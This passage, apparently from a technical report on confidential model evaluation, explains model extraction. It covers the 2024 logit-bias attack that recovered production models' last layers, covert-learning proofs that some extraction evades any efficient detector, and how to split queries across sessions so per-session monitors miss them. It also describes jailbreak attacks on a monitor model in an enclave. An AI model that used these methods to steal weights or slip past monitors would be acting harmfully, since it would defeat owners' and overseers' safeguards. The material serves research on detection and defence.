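Setting the threshold requires a long history of honest sessions, which evaluations will take years to supply. A detector like Khilar's compares each new score with the scores of n past sessions, so the strongest possible result is that the new score is the highest of n + 1. To keep false alarms to 1%, it needs at least 99 past sessions. An owner who hosts 40 a year would wait about two and a half years, and sorting the sessions by declared subject would lengthen the wait for each subject.

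The slow campaign gradually shifted the baseline on the chat service. An evaluator cannot do the same to a baseline that both sides fixed in advance, but a baseline that grows with each new session is vulnerable, especially while it is small. One dishonest session among the first 20 would make up 5% of the baseline. In tests by its developers, the discrepancy test's false alarm rate on honest windows rose from 1.1% to 62.7% when attack queries made up 5% of the reference set.

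## The 2024 extraction of a production model's last layer

Khilar's copier needed questions that would teach a student model mathematics, and those questions revealed the copying. A copier who wants the model's own parameters can use almost any questions, as long as the answers contain numbers as well as text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on models that OpenAI was then selling.

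### How scores reveal the last layer

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has h columns and one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The hidden size h is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the Llama models, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

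This table describes a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two. The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Scores for prompt 1 | Scores for prompt 2 | Scores for prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | −1, 2 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The secret hidden vectors for the three prompts are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). Every score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 1 minus the score for prompt 2. The scores for a fourth prompt would also be a mixture of the first two columns, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The rank of the stacked scores is the smallest number of columns that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here it is two, so the attacker learns that the hidden size is two.

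The same columns almost reveal W. Columns 1 and 2 together equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G made of the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G and can't learn it from queries, as with the exact weights of the networks that Jagielski and colleagues studied. But the attacker can predict scores without G. If a fourth prompt gives A and B a score of 1 each, C, D and E must score 2, 1 and 0. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness independently and, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), use this shortcut to work out a model's full list of scores from a small part of it.

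Computers round their numbers, so in practice the columns are never exact mixtures of each other. Attackers instead compute singular values, which measure how far the columns extend in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and came within one of the true hidden size on five. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other eleven directions.

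### What the attack cost

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But customers could add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens, for example to ban a word. A large enough bias put any token in the top five, so an attacker could read its log-probability and subtract the bias. Each query exposed four new scores, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries per prompt.

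Carlini and colleagues ran the attack with OpenAI's permission on five models that were available in January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Queries to find the size | Cost of the size | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
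| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Carlini and colleagues extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage. After they allowed for the unknown G, their copies differed from the real weights by less than 0.0007 on average. They then deleted the data.

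Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true size was 4,096 because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would make the estimate too high. The guess is weakly supported, since babbage-002's hidden size of 1,536 is not a power of two.

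If gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden size of 4,096 and about 7 billion active parameters, as Finlayson and colleagues think likely, its last layer would hold only about 6% of them, or 410 million. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because the computation before the last step isn't a simple multiplication. They know of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and they leave open whether such attacks threaten owners more than distillation does. The hidden size does hint at how large a model is, which its owner may want to keep secret.

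### What the providers changed

The team's announcement, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers had the idea in 2020, realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models, and warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the customary 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024 by stopping the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reported. Anthropic had never offered a bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable.

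The changes made the attack require more queries but did not rule it out. An attacker who sees no log-probabilities can still adjust the bias until the model chooses a different token, which reveals the difference between two scores. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about fifteen times as many. Finlayson and colleagues note that their shortcut greatly reduces the queries needed for further outputs once an attacker has collected the first few thousand. They know of no way to recover full outputs from an interface with no bias setting, but customers use the setting to block words and steer text.

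Storing the model at lower precision doesn't conceal its hidden size. Carlini and colleagues reduced Llama 7B from 16 bits per number to 8 and then 4, and recovered the same hidden size with the same number of queries. But owners can mislead an attacker about the size. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 by adding small random components to its last layer.

Later work has concentrated on what the remaining numbers give away:

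- *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) analyses interfaces that return only the K highest scores. The attacker learns nothing about any other token's score except that it is no higher than the lowest one shown. In the toy model with K = 2, prompt 1 would reveal the scores of C and A and show only that the others are at most 2.
- Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, needed only one call and no bias to discover the number format a model uses. Softmax shifts all the scores by the same amount, so they searched for the shift that turns all 20 values back into numbers the format can represent. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format, while GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used a 32-bit one.
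- *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 scores let a classifier predict attributes that the query hadn't asked about, with better than chance accuracy after as few as 100 examples. This matters to evaluators, because an enclave that sent scores to the owner as evidence for an alarm might reveal something about the questions.

### What a detector could see

Carlini and colleagues used random prompts, and Finlayson and colleagues tested their own method with one-token prompts. The attack needs prompts that produce different hidden vectors, and almost any varied set does. A detector that reads only the content of the queries will therefore find little evidence of the attack.

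An evaluator's ordinary questions would also be enough for the extraction if the enclave returned every score. Each token of an answer comes with a full list of scores, so a 300-word answer, roughly 400 tokens, supplies about 400 columns. Eleven such answers would supply about 4,400 columns, more than a hidden size of 4,096. An honest evaluator who requested this output would hold the same data as an attacker, whether or not they did the algebra.

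The 2024 attack left traces in the query settings, because the attacker had to send the same prompt thousands of times with different logit biases. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased queries per prompt. The owner could not base this limit on the model's hidden size, because the limit would then reveal that size. The owner would also have to pool the query records of all its users, which is a privacy risk. These problems are smaller in an enclave with one known evaluator, where a program could count repeated prompts and then delete the count. But the owner can avoid counting altogether by offering no bias setting and releasing no lists of scores.

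### Evaluations that need the numbers

Some legitimate tests need token probabilities. Trask and colleagues list audits of token-level likelihoods among the evaluations for which evaluators ask for a model's weights.

Tests of memorisation are the clearest case. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures how likely a model is to continue a passage word for word. The method runs the whole passage through the model once, reads the probability of each of the last 50 tokens and adds up the logarithms. If each token has a probability of 90%, the continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An evaluator who saw only text would need around 200 attempts to see that continuation once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends the measurement to near-copies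 by following many likely continuations at once, which requires the probabilities at every step.

Other tests use the probabilities to measure a model's uncertainty. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) asks a model for a number and averages the five most likely tokens, weighted by probability. If a model gives 70 a probability of 60%, 80 a probability of 30% and 60 a probability of 10%, its belief is 72. Finlayson and colleagues want full scores so that customers can detect when a provider has quietly changed the model, since each model's scores fit only its own W.

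A program inside the enclave could do most of this arithmetic and release only the result.

| Test | What the program reads | What it could release | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | The probability of each token in a passage | One probability per passage | Which words the model was unsure of, and results under other sampling settings |
| Numerical beliefs | The five likeliest tokens | One average per question | How widely the probabilities were spread |
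| Model identity | Full lists of scores | A verdict that two sets of scores match | The chance to repeat the check later on the public API |

The first two losses are tolerable if the evaluator plans ahead. It can ask for results under several sampling settings in the same run, or for a measure of spread alongside each average. But it can't think of a new analysis afterwards and apply it to the old data, which is often necessary after a surprising result. The loss in the third row is harder to repair, because the evaluator needs numbers from both models to compare them.

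These summaries reveal very little of the last layer. The rank method needs scores for more than h tokens on more than h prompts, where h is the hidden size. For a hidden size of 4,096, that is about 16.8 million scores. A session that releases one number for each of 10,000 questions provides only 10,000 numbers. Even if a dishonest evaluator made every "passage" a single token to read individual scores, it could fill only a 100 × 100 table.

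### Counting the bits

Limiting output can protect a secret no matter how the attacker chooses its queries, because an answer can't carry more information than its length allows. Carlini and colleagues use this argument to judge their attack that doesn't use log-probabilities. Recovering l scores, each in a range of width B, to within an error ε takes l · log₂(B/ε) bits. Each reply is one of l tokens, so it carries at most log₂ l bits, and the attacker needs at least l · log₂(B/ε) / log₂ l queries. With biases on at most 300 tokens at a time, the minimum is about three queries per score at the precision of their best attack, which used 3.7.

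Kaneko and Baldwin propose a more general rule in their 2025 paper *Bits Leaked per Query*. They argue that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the average number of bits that one answer reveals about the secret the attacker wants. They tested the rule on seven models and three kinds of attack: stealing the developer's hidden instructions, getting a model to produce harmful content, and recovering text that a developer had tried to make the model forget. When attackers adapted to earlier answers, halving the bits leaked per answer roughly doubled the queries they needed. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only answers, about a hundred when they also saw scores, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning.

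The general formula can't be right as stated. Suppose the secret is a yes or no and a single answer reveals it. That answer leaks one bit, so for a failure rate of 1% the formula gives a minimum of log₂ 100 queries, or about seven, when one is enough. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a correct version for a secret with K equally likely values, N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I, which follows the same logic as Carlini and colleagues' count.

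None of the three attacks is model extraction, but this version also applies when the target is a specific set of parameters. If each entry in a 100,000 × 4,096 last layer holds 8 unpredictable bits, the layer holds 3.3 billion. A 300-word answer is about 2 kilobytes of text, so it can reveal at most 16,000 bits. To succeed 99% of the time, an attacker needs at least 200,000 answers, or twenty sessions of 10,000. If each answer came with a full list of 16-bit scores for every token, the minimum would fall to about five answers.

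This protects only secrets that take many bits to describe. The hidden size is probably one of about a hundred plausible values, which is less than seven bits, so a single answer could reveal it without exceeding the bound. The bound is even less useful against distillation, because the copier doesn't need to recover any particular set of numbers. Khilar's student model improved after only 1,000 answers, which contain far less data than the 410-megabyte last layer, so an owner who wants to limit distillation has to withhold the transcript itself.

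## Covert learning and the proof that some extraction cannot be detected

Evaluators often need more than a score, so owners still have reason to check queries for extraction. Every detector described so far has missed some attacks, and better designs might fix some of those failures. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, no detector with realistic computing time can tell a copier from an honest client, unless a widely used mathematical assumption is false.

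### Learning in front of an observer

The proof grew out of a problem in drug discovery. Drug companies pay outside laboratories to test which molecules bind to a protein, and they don't want the laboratories to sell the results or guess the idea behind the tests. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether a scientist can choose experiments that teach her the answer while someone who sees every experiment and result learns almost nothing. They pointed out that the same mathematics applies to model extraction, where the copier corresponds to the scientist, the model to the protein, and the owner's detector to the observer.

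The observer always learns something, because it sees inputs paired with their answers. Canetti and Karchmer therefore compare it with someone who has only random examples, meaning inputs drawn at random together with the model's answers to them. A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a copy whose error is at most ε above that of the best copy in the family it is considering.
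- **Privacy:** an efficient program called a simulator, given only random examples, can produce fake records of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real record.

A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If an efficient observer can't tell the fake record from the real one, then anything it could work out from watching the learner, it could also have worked out from random examples. The simulator also isn't given the family of copies the learner is considering, so the queries can't reveal that either.

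The second condition protects the learner only when the model is hard to learn from random examples. If random examples are enough, which Canetti and Karchmer call the trivial case, the learner can send random queries, and the observer can make the same copy.

### Hiding a query in two halves

A parity function is a very simple model with a secret string of bits. Given an input of the same length, it counts the positions where both the input and the secret have a 1, and returns 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. With the secret 1010, only the first and third positions matter. Anyone who can choose the inputs can steal the secret by querying the model with 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, because each answer is one bit of the secret. A detector would detect that every query contains a single 1.

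Parity functions help the copier because the answer to the sum of two queries is the sum of their answers, where strings are added position by position and 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the secret is 1010 and the copier wants f(0110). It asks 1011 in one session and gets 0, because the query and the secret both have a 1 in two positions, an even number. In another session it asks 1101 and gets 1. The two queries add up to 0110, so f(0110) = 0 + 1 = 1.

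The copier picked 1011 by tossing four coins, so that query is unrelated to its aim. The other query, 1011 plus 0110, was also equally likely to be any of the 16 possible strings. A detector in either session sees one random string, which gives it no basis for flagging the query.

An observer of both sessions can add the queries and get 0110. This would be easy to automate in a longer attack. A copier trying to learn single bits of a 128-bit secret would send pairs of strings that differ in exactly one position. 256 random strings form 32,640 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair differs in exactly one position is less than one in 10³¹.

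### A mask that one observer cannot remove

Canetti and Karchmer remove this weakness by assuming that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. If somebody hands out random strings along with their parities under an n-bit secret, about n answers are enough to find the secret, because each answer is a linear equation. If a small share of the answers is wrong, adding the equations together to solve them also adds up their errors. With 10,000 unknown bits and 1% of the answers wrong, the chance that 10,000 equations picked by an attacker are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴³.

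In symbols, A is a table of random bits, s is the secret, e is a string with few 1s, and r is a string of random bits. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell (A, As + e) from (A, r). Nobody has proved it, but cryptographers have relied on it for a long time, and Alekhnovich built an encryption scheme on a version of it in 2003.

The paper's warm-up applies this to a parity function that sometimes answers wrongly. Each bit of the model's secret k is 1 with probability 1/√n, and the model gives a wrong answer with the same probability. For n = 10,000, that means about 100 ones in the secret and 1% wrong answers. The copier learns one bit of k as follows:

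1. It draws n random strings, asks the model about each one and keeps the answers.
2. It privately picks a small random subset of those strings, about √n of them, and adds them together. It then flips about √n random positions of the result. This is the mask.
3. It adds the query it really wants to ask, which has a single 1 in the position of the bit it is after, and sends the sum to the model.
4. To the model's reply, it adds the earlier answers for the strings in its private subset. The mask's contribution cancels, which leaves the bit it wanted plus some errors.
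5. It repeats this with fresh masks and takes a majority vote.

Each position of the masked query is a noisy parity of the private subset, so under the assumption the whole query looks like random bits. The model's replies are noisy parities of k, so they look like random bits too. The simulator for this case can therefore output random strings and random bits without consulting the model. Adding queries together no longer helps the observer, because it doesn't know which hundred of the 10,000 strings to add, and the flipped positions prevent any exact match.

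Hiding this way takes the copier far more queries. About one of the hundred earlier answers it adds up will be wrong, and about one of the flipped positions will coincide with a 1 in k. An odd total of these errors reverses the result. Canetti and Karchmer prove only that each decoded bit is right more than 50.1% of the time. At n = 10,000 the rate is about 50.9%, so the copier needs roughly 70,000 repetitions, or about 1.4 billion queries, to be 99% sure of the whole secret. A copier who didn't hide could ask for each bit seven times and finish in 70,000 queries. Masks half as dense would need only about 1,300 repetitions, but they would be easier to see through.

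### From parities to decision trees

The main result covers decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and follow the branches to a label. Any function of yes-or-no inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parity functions, where each weight measures how strongly the function agrees with that parity. For a small tree, a few parities, each depending on only a few inputs, account for most of the total weight.

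Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm finds the heavy parities by asking chosen questions. Canetti and Karchmer mask those questions much as in the warm-up. The copier can't decode any single answer reliably, but together the answers are biased slightly toward the correct values, which is enough to identify the heavy parities. The masking noise hides parities that depend on many inputs, but approximating a small tree doesn't require them. The copy is a weighted sum of parities, and its error is at most four times that of the best small tree, plus ε.

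This version needs the stronger assumption that even programs allowed to run for about 2^√n steps cannot solve the noisy parity problem. It also assumes that inputs are uniformly random, so each yes-or-no feature is an independent fair coin toss.

With the published settings, learning a tree of size ten on 100 yes-or-no inputs with ε = 0.1 would take roughly 10¹⁸ queries, far too many for any real session. Canetti and Karchmer chose these settings to make the proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer. But someone copying such a small tree would have little need to disguise their queries. Holmgren and Jawale (2023) note in *Locally Covert Learning* that decision trees can be learned from random examples alone in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

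### Spreading the queries over several servers

Holmgren and Jawale went back to the simpler trick of splitting a query into pieces that each look random. Their copier sends its queries to k servers that all hold the same model. Even if any k − 1 of the servers pool their records, they learn no more than they would from random examples. In the earlier example, a copier with three sessions could ask 1011, 0111 and 1010. Any two of these are a pair of random strings, but all three add up to 0110.

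The method finds heavy parities of any length, so it can copy any function that is a sum of a few parities. Such functions probably can't be learned from random examples even in quasi-polynomial time. The proof needs no hardness assumption and holds against observers with unlimited computing power, as long as at least one server does not collude.

The number of queries grows exponentially with k. To find every parity with a weight of at least 0.1, the copier needs on the order of 10,000 groups of queries per measurement with two servers and 100 million with four.

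Holmgren and Jawale also explain why a learner can hide from a single observer who sees everything only if that observer has limited computing power. An unlimited observer could work backwards from the queries to random choices that would have produced them, then follow the learner's own steps to the same copy. Hiding from a single all-seeing observer therefore depends on some problem being too hard for it to solve.

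In a confidential evaluation, each session acts as a separate server if the detector's memory is erased when the enclave shuts down. A copier can then hide the extraction by splitting its queries across sessions, without masking them or relying on unproven assumptions. If detectors kept a history across sessions, they would together act as one observer, and the copier would again face the overhead of masking.

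### Why an efficient detector cannot win

Canetti and Karchmer already noted that their algorithms could get around query monitors such as PRADA. Monitors that estimate how much of the model a client could have copied, such as the one in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), would also fail, because a covert copier knows the masks and can recover far more from the same answers than the monitor can.

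Karchmer developed the connection to extraction in 2023. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, cite his work on "undetectable" model stealing and describe how covert learning algorithms can fool any detector that runs in polynomial time. The result turns on two properties that an owner would want. A complete defence lets honest clients through (a different use of the word from the learner's completeness above), and a sound defence stops anybody who is extracting the model. For small decision trees with random inputs, an efficient detector that is complete can't also be sound:

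1. Suppose the detector is complete, so that clients who send random inputs set off the alarm at most 1% of the time.
2. By the privacy condition, no efficient program can tell a covert copier's record of queries and answers from a record of random inputs with their true answers.
3. The detector is itself an efficient program that reads such a record and returns yes or no. If it flagged copiers noticeably more than 1% of the time, it would be telling the two records apart, and the owner could use it to solve the noisy parity problem.
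4. So the detector catches at most about 1% of copiers, and the rest leave with working copies.

Loosening the threshold doesn't help. A detector that flags half of the copiers also flags about half of the honest clients, which is no better than flagging clients at random.

Khilar's limit on detection in chat traffic requires no hardness assumption, but it applies only when honest users behave exactly like the copier. In covert learning, the copier's queries differ from honest ones, but the difference is too hard to compute. The copier also doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

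### How far the result reaches

Running the detector in an enclave does not change this argument. In the proof, the detector already sees every query and answer, in order and in plain text, which is the most an enclave could provide. The proof holds even if the observer chooses the model, so full knowledge of the weights does not help the detector either.

Checking the whole prompt set at upload doesn't help either, because none of the copier's queries depends on an earlier answer, so it can prepare the full list in advance. The owner also wouldn't find anything by reading the evaluator's code, since the evaluator can compute the masks on its own machines and upload only a list of strings.

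The proof depends on honest clients sending random inputs. That is believable for some models, since an auditor testing a loan-approval tree, for example, might well generate applicants at random. But if honest clients send only photographs or sentences, the owner can immediately reject random strings. Masking also requires that the sum of two acceptable inputs be acceptable, which is true of bit strings but not of English questions.

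The theorem also does not apply to language models, which are not small decision trees. Anand and colleagues observed in 2025 that researchers had made little progress on new covert learning algorithms, perhaps because the definition is so demanding and the hardness assumptions are unavoidable. In any case, distilling a language model falls into the case that Canetti and Karchmer call trivial, because the student model can learn from ordinary questions and the copier does not need to disguise them. Detection is then limited by how closely honest users resemble copiers.

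The copier also needs the answers to leave the enclave, because it decodes them with the private subsets it kept. It could send the subsets in with its scoring code and decode inside, but it would still have to get the copy out through the agreed result. A cap on queries would also stop the attack as published, since even the warm-up would take well over 100,000 sessions of 10,000 queries each.

### Copiers who check the answers

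An owner might respond to suspicion by altering its answers, as the US agencies advised in September 2026. Canetti and Karchmer also designed algorithms for a learner who might receive false answers. The learner starts with random examples it trusts. In each round it randomly sends either masked learning queries or inputs whose answers it already knows. Both kinds look like random strings, so whoever alters the answers can't confine the changes to the learning rounds. The learner stops if it receives a wrong answer to an input whose answer it knows.

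A copier would have to collect its trusted examples before the owner became suspicious, or from another source such as a public API. An honest evaluator could use the same idea to check that nobody had tampered with the model's replies. The evaluator would mix in questions it had already asked a trusted version of the model and compare the answers. This works only if the model answers the same question consistently.

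### When hardness helps the owner

Covert learning works only where random examples are hard to learn from, and an owner can use the same hardness as a defense. If the owner can ensure that a client receives only random examples, copying the model would require solving a problem that is believed to be intractable. An enclave can ensure this by drawing the inputs itself from a random seed that it generates after the session starts. The detector then compares each query with the enclave's list and raises an alarm at any difference. It never flags an honest client, and a client who passes has learned only what can be learned from random examples. A statistical test can't provide the same assurance, because masked queries pass any efficient test of randomness.

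Releasing scores instead of answers can make copying harder still. A score here is an approximate average over random inputs, such as how often the model agrees with a given guess, and learning theorists call a request for one a statistical query. Suppose a model is a parity function with a 128-bit secret and never makes mistakes. Slightly more than 128 random examples are normally enough to find the secret. With only scores, the copier can guess a secret and ask how often that guess agrees with the model. A correct guess agrees every time and any other guess agrees half the time, so each wrong guess rules out only one of 3 × 10³⁸ possible secrets. Anand and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by Kearns that no choice of scores avoids this exponential growth in requests as the secret gets longer, provided the scores are not too precise.

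The enclave again has to draw the inputs, because an evaluator who can submit a one-question test can read the model's answer from the score. Releasing full examples as well as scores also weakens the protection quickly. Anand and colleagues describe a learner who first sees some random examples in full and then switches to statistical queries. After 118 independent examples, only 1,024 secrets remain possible, and about 1,024 scores are enough to find the right one.

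Similar results exist for neural networks, but they cover a narrow case. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof by Das and colleagues about deep networks with random weights. It shows that any method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, such as gradient descent, the usual way to train a student model, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth before its copy matches the original. But trained networks are not random, and distillation doesn't require an exact copy, so the owner of a language model can't count on extraction being this hard. Drawing the inputs inside the enclave would not help either, because an evaluation has to use the evaluator's own questions, and a dishonest evaluator can fill the whole pool with questions worth learning from.

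## Three systems that check content the checker may not read

An owner who wants to detect extraction in an evaluation therefore has to check questions it is not allowed to read. Network engineers have faced a similar problem for years. Schools and companies run devices that scan traffic for attacks and forbidden sites, but encryption makes the traffic unreadable to those devices. Two research groups found ways to check encrypted traffic without decrypting it. In September 2026, a third group put a monitor model inside an enclave, between parties who distrust each other. None of the three groups was trying to detect extraction, but all of them measured the overhead of hidden checking.

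### Matching encrypted traffic against secret rules

*BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015) describes a system with four parties. A sender and a receiver, such as a student and a website, exchange encrypted traffic. The student's university runs a device between them that looks for attacks. A security company writes and signs the rules, which consist mostly of suspicious words. The device holds the rules, but the sender and receiver can't read them, because an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them and because the company sells them.

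The traffic travels under ordinary encryption, and the sender adds a second version that the device can search:

1. The sender cuts the text into overlapping pieces of eight characters. "alice apple" gives "alice ap", "lice app" and so on.
2. It encrypts each piece t as E(E(k, t), s). E(key, text) is a standard cipher, k is a key that only the sender and receiver know, and s is a number that changes whenever the same piece occurs again.
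3. For each suspicious word r, the device holds E(k, r). It computes E(E(k, r), s) and compares the result with what the sender sent. If r and t are the same, the values match. If not, the sender's value looks random.
4. The receiver decrypts the ordinary traffic, repeats the first two steps and checks that the sender left nothing out.

The device must obtain E(k, r) without learning k or showing r to the sender or receiver. For each word, they therefore prepare a garbled circuit, a scrambled program that hides k and that the device can run once on one input. The program first checks the security company's signature, so the university can't search for words of its own choosing.

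A match tells the university which word appeared and where, even if the rest of the rule did not match. In a second mode, a single match also gives the university the key to the whole connection. Sherry and colleagues needed that mode to support every rule. In four sets of intrusion rules, matching single words was enough for at most 5% of the rules, and matching several words and their positions was enough for 29% to 67%. The rest needed more complicated searches of the decrypted text.

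On traffic from a hacking contest, a version that encrypts fewer pieces found 99% of the attacks that Snort, a widely used scanner, would have found in unencrypted traffic. It scanned 166 megabits per second, compared with Snort's 85. The main drawback was the time needed to prepare the rules, which was 97 seconds per connection for 3,000 rules. Each garbled circuit is 599 kilobytes, so each end would have to send about 6 gigabytes to cover the roughly 10,000 words in those rules. Researchers are still working on this step, for example in *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025).

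The design fails if one party controls both the device and the rules, because that party can add sensitive words and see whether they match. An owner who wrote the rules for an evaluation and received the alarms could use a rule, like a specially trained classifier, to find out whether a particular question was in the test. Someone the evaluator trusts would therefore have to write or approve the rules.

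### Making the sender prove compliance

In *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022), the sender does the checking. The main example is a school that has to block adult sites. A browser looks up a site's address before visiting it, and if the lookup is encrypted, the school can't see which site it is for. The school writes the policy and by default gives every client a copy. The scheme requires no changes to the server that answers the lookups.

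The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each lookup. This proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is y = C(x; w), where C is a program both sides know, x is the encrypted message the school can see, w is the secret key material only the client has, and y is the answer "allowed". C decrypts the message, finds the name of the site and checks it against the blocklist.

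The last step uses an alphabetical list of blocked sites. If badger.com and cactus.com are neighbours on the list, banana.com can't be on it. The client proves that it knows two neighbouring entries with its own site between them, without revealing any of the three names. With two million blocked sites, this step took only about a fifth of the computation.

The decryption is harder, because common encryption methods let a cheat make one encrypted message that decrypts to two texts under two keys. The client could then prove that one text is allowed while the server reads the other. Grubbs and colleagues prevent this by also proving that the key is the one the client and server agreed when they connected. Proving this directly took 94 seconds, and a shortcut reduced the time to 16.5 seconds. A proof about an evaluator's questions would need a similar link to the questions the model actually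 receives.

Once the connection was set up, generating a proof for the simplest kind of lookup took 3.1 seconds on an eight-core machine. The proof was 128 bytes long, and the school needed less than 5 milliseconds to check it. In *Zombie*, Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues call the earlier performance impractical and move most of the proving into the idle time between requests.

The school learns only that a message complies. If a message breaks the policy, the client's software can't produce a proof, so it reports an error to the user and sends nothing. Only the client would therefore learn of false alarms, which an honest evaluator would like, but a dishonest one could privately revise its questions until they passed. Keeping the policy secret would not entirely prevent this. Grubbs and colleagues sketch a version in which the client learns whether one site at a time is on a hidden blocklist,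 but the client could still test many sites without the school seeing which ones.

### A monitor model inside an enclave

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) deals with ordinary language, which fixed rules handle badly. One party has a private document and marks some items in it as sensitive. Others send private questions about it. For a passage on Old English, the sensitive items might be the names Tyne and Mercia, and someone might ask which century the Vikings invaded in. The questioner should learn "the ninth century" but neither name. Neither side trusts the other or the company that runs the server, but all of them trust the makers of the hardware.

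The document's owner writes the rules as a list of sensitive items, which only the software in the enclave reads. Duddu and He train a language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters to resist requests for sensitive items, and this model answers each question. A second model, Qwen3-8B, then decides whether the answer reveals a listed item directly or indirectly. If it does, Qwen3-8B rewrites the answer without the item. If Qwen3-8B's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as flagged.

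The enclave also signs a chain of fingerprints that covers the model, the inputs, the answer and the verdict. Anyone with the published fingerprints can confirm that this monitor judged this answer. A detector could use the same chain to prove to an owner that it read the questions the model received.

Duddu and He tested the monitor on three tasks, with three answering models and 200 test records per task. The table gives the range across the models.

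| Task | False alarms | Missed leaks | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of leaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 93% to 100% | 93% to 98% |
| Questions to a private database | 9 to 19 | 2 to 12 | 68% to 91% | 87% to 90% |
| Finding what several private sets have in common | 1 to 6 | 6 to 13 | 87% to 99% | 75% to 95% |

The monitor did worse on tasks less like simple question answering. In the database task, it raised 19 false alarms on about 112 harmless answers, a false positive rate of roughly 17%. That rate does little harm when an alarm only leads to a rewrite, but it would be far too high if an alarm ended an evaluation.

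Duddu and He tried three kinds of attack. The first automatically disguised the request, the second put dozens of examples of the forbidden behaviour before the request, and the third asked the model to describe or spell out the sensitive items instead of naming them. Without defences, the first two made some models reveal sensitive items every time. With the training and the monitor together, at most about 5% of answers leaked on average in any test. They also report that attacks optimised against the model and the monitor together were not effective against a model that had received the training.

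The measurements may undercount leaks for two reasons. Qwen3-8B also judged whether answers leaked indirectly, so it may have missed the leaks that the monitor couldn't recognise. An automatic tool picked the sensitive items, and leaks of any items it missed did not count.

A model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document, but the monitor took another 8.6 seconds to check the answer, and a rewrite added 29.4 more. At that speed, the monitor would need about 24 hours to check 10,000 answers, though checking several at once would shorten this. The delay also leaks information. The answering model pads its output so that its running time reveals nothing, but a reply that takes 40 seconds instead of 11 suggests that the monitor flagged it.

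An evaluation could reuse the monitor but not the training, because the training changes the model being tested. The training also lowered scores on general knowledge tests by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

### One message or a whole history

All three systems look for something specified in advance, such as a word, a site or a sensitive item. Each distillation question can be harmless on its own, so a detector has to evaluate the questions together.

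| System | What one check covers | What it remembers | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindBox | One connection | How often each listed word has appeared | The cipher, the rule writer and at least one honest end |
| Zero-knowledge middlebox | One message | Nothing about earlier messages | The mathematics and whoever generated the setup file |
| Trusted model environment | One answer | Nothing about earlier answers | The hardware makers and the monitor's accuracy |

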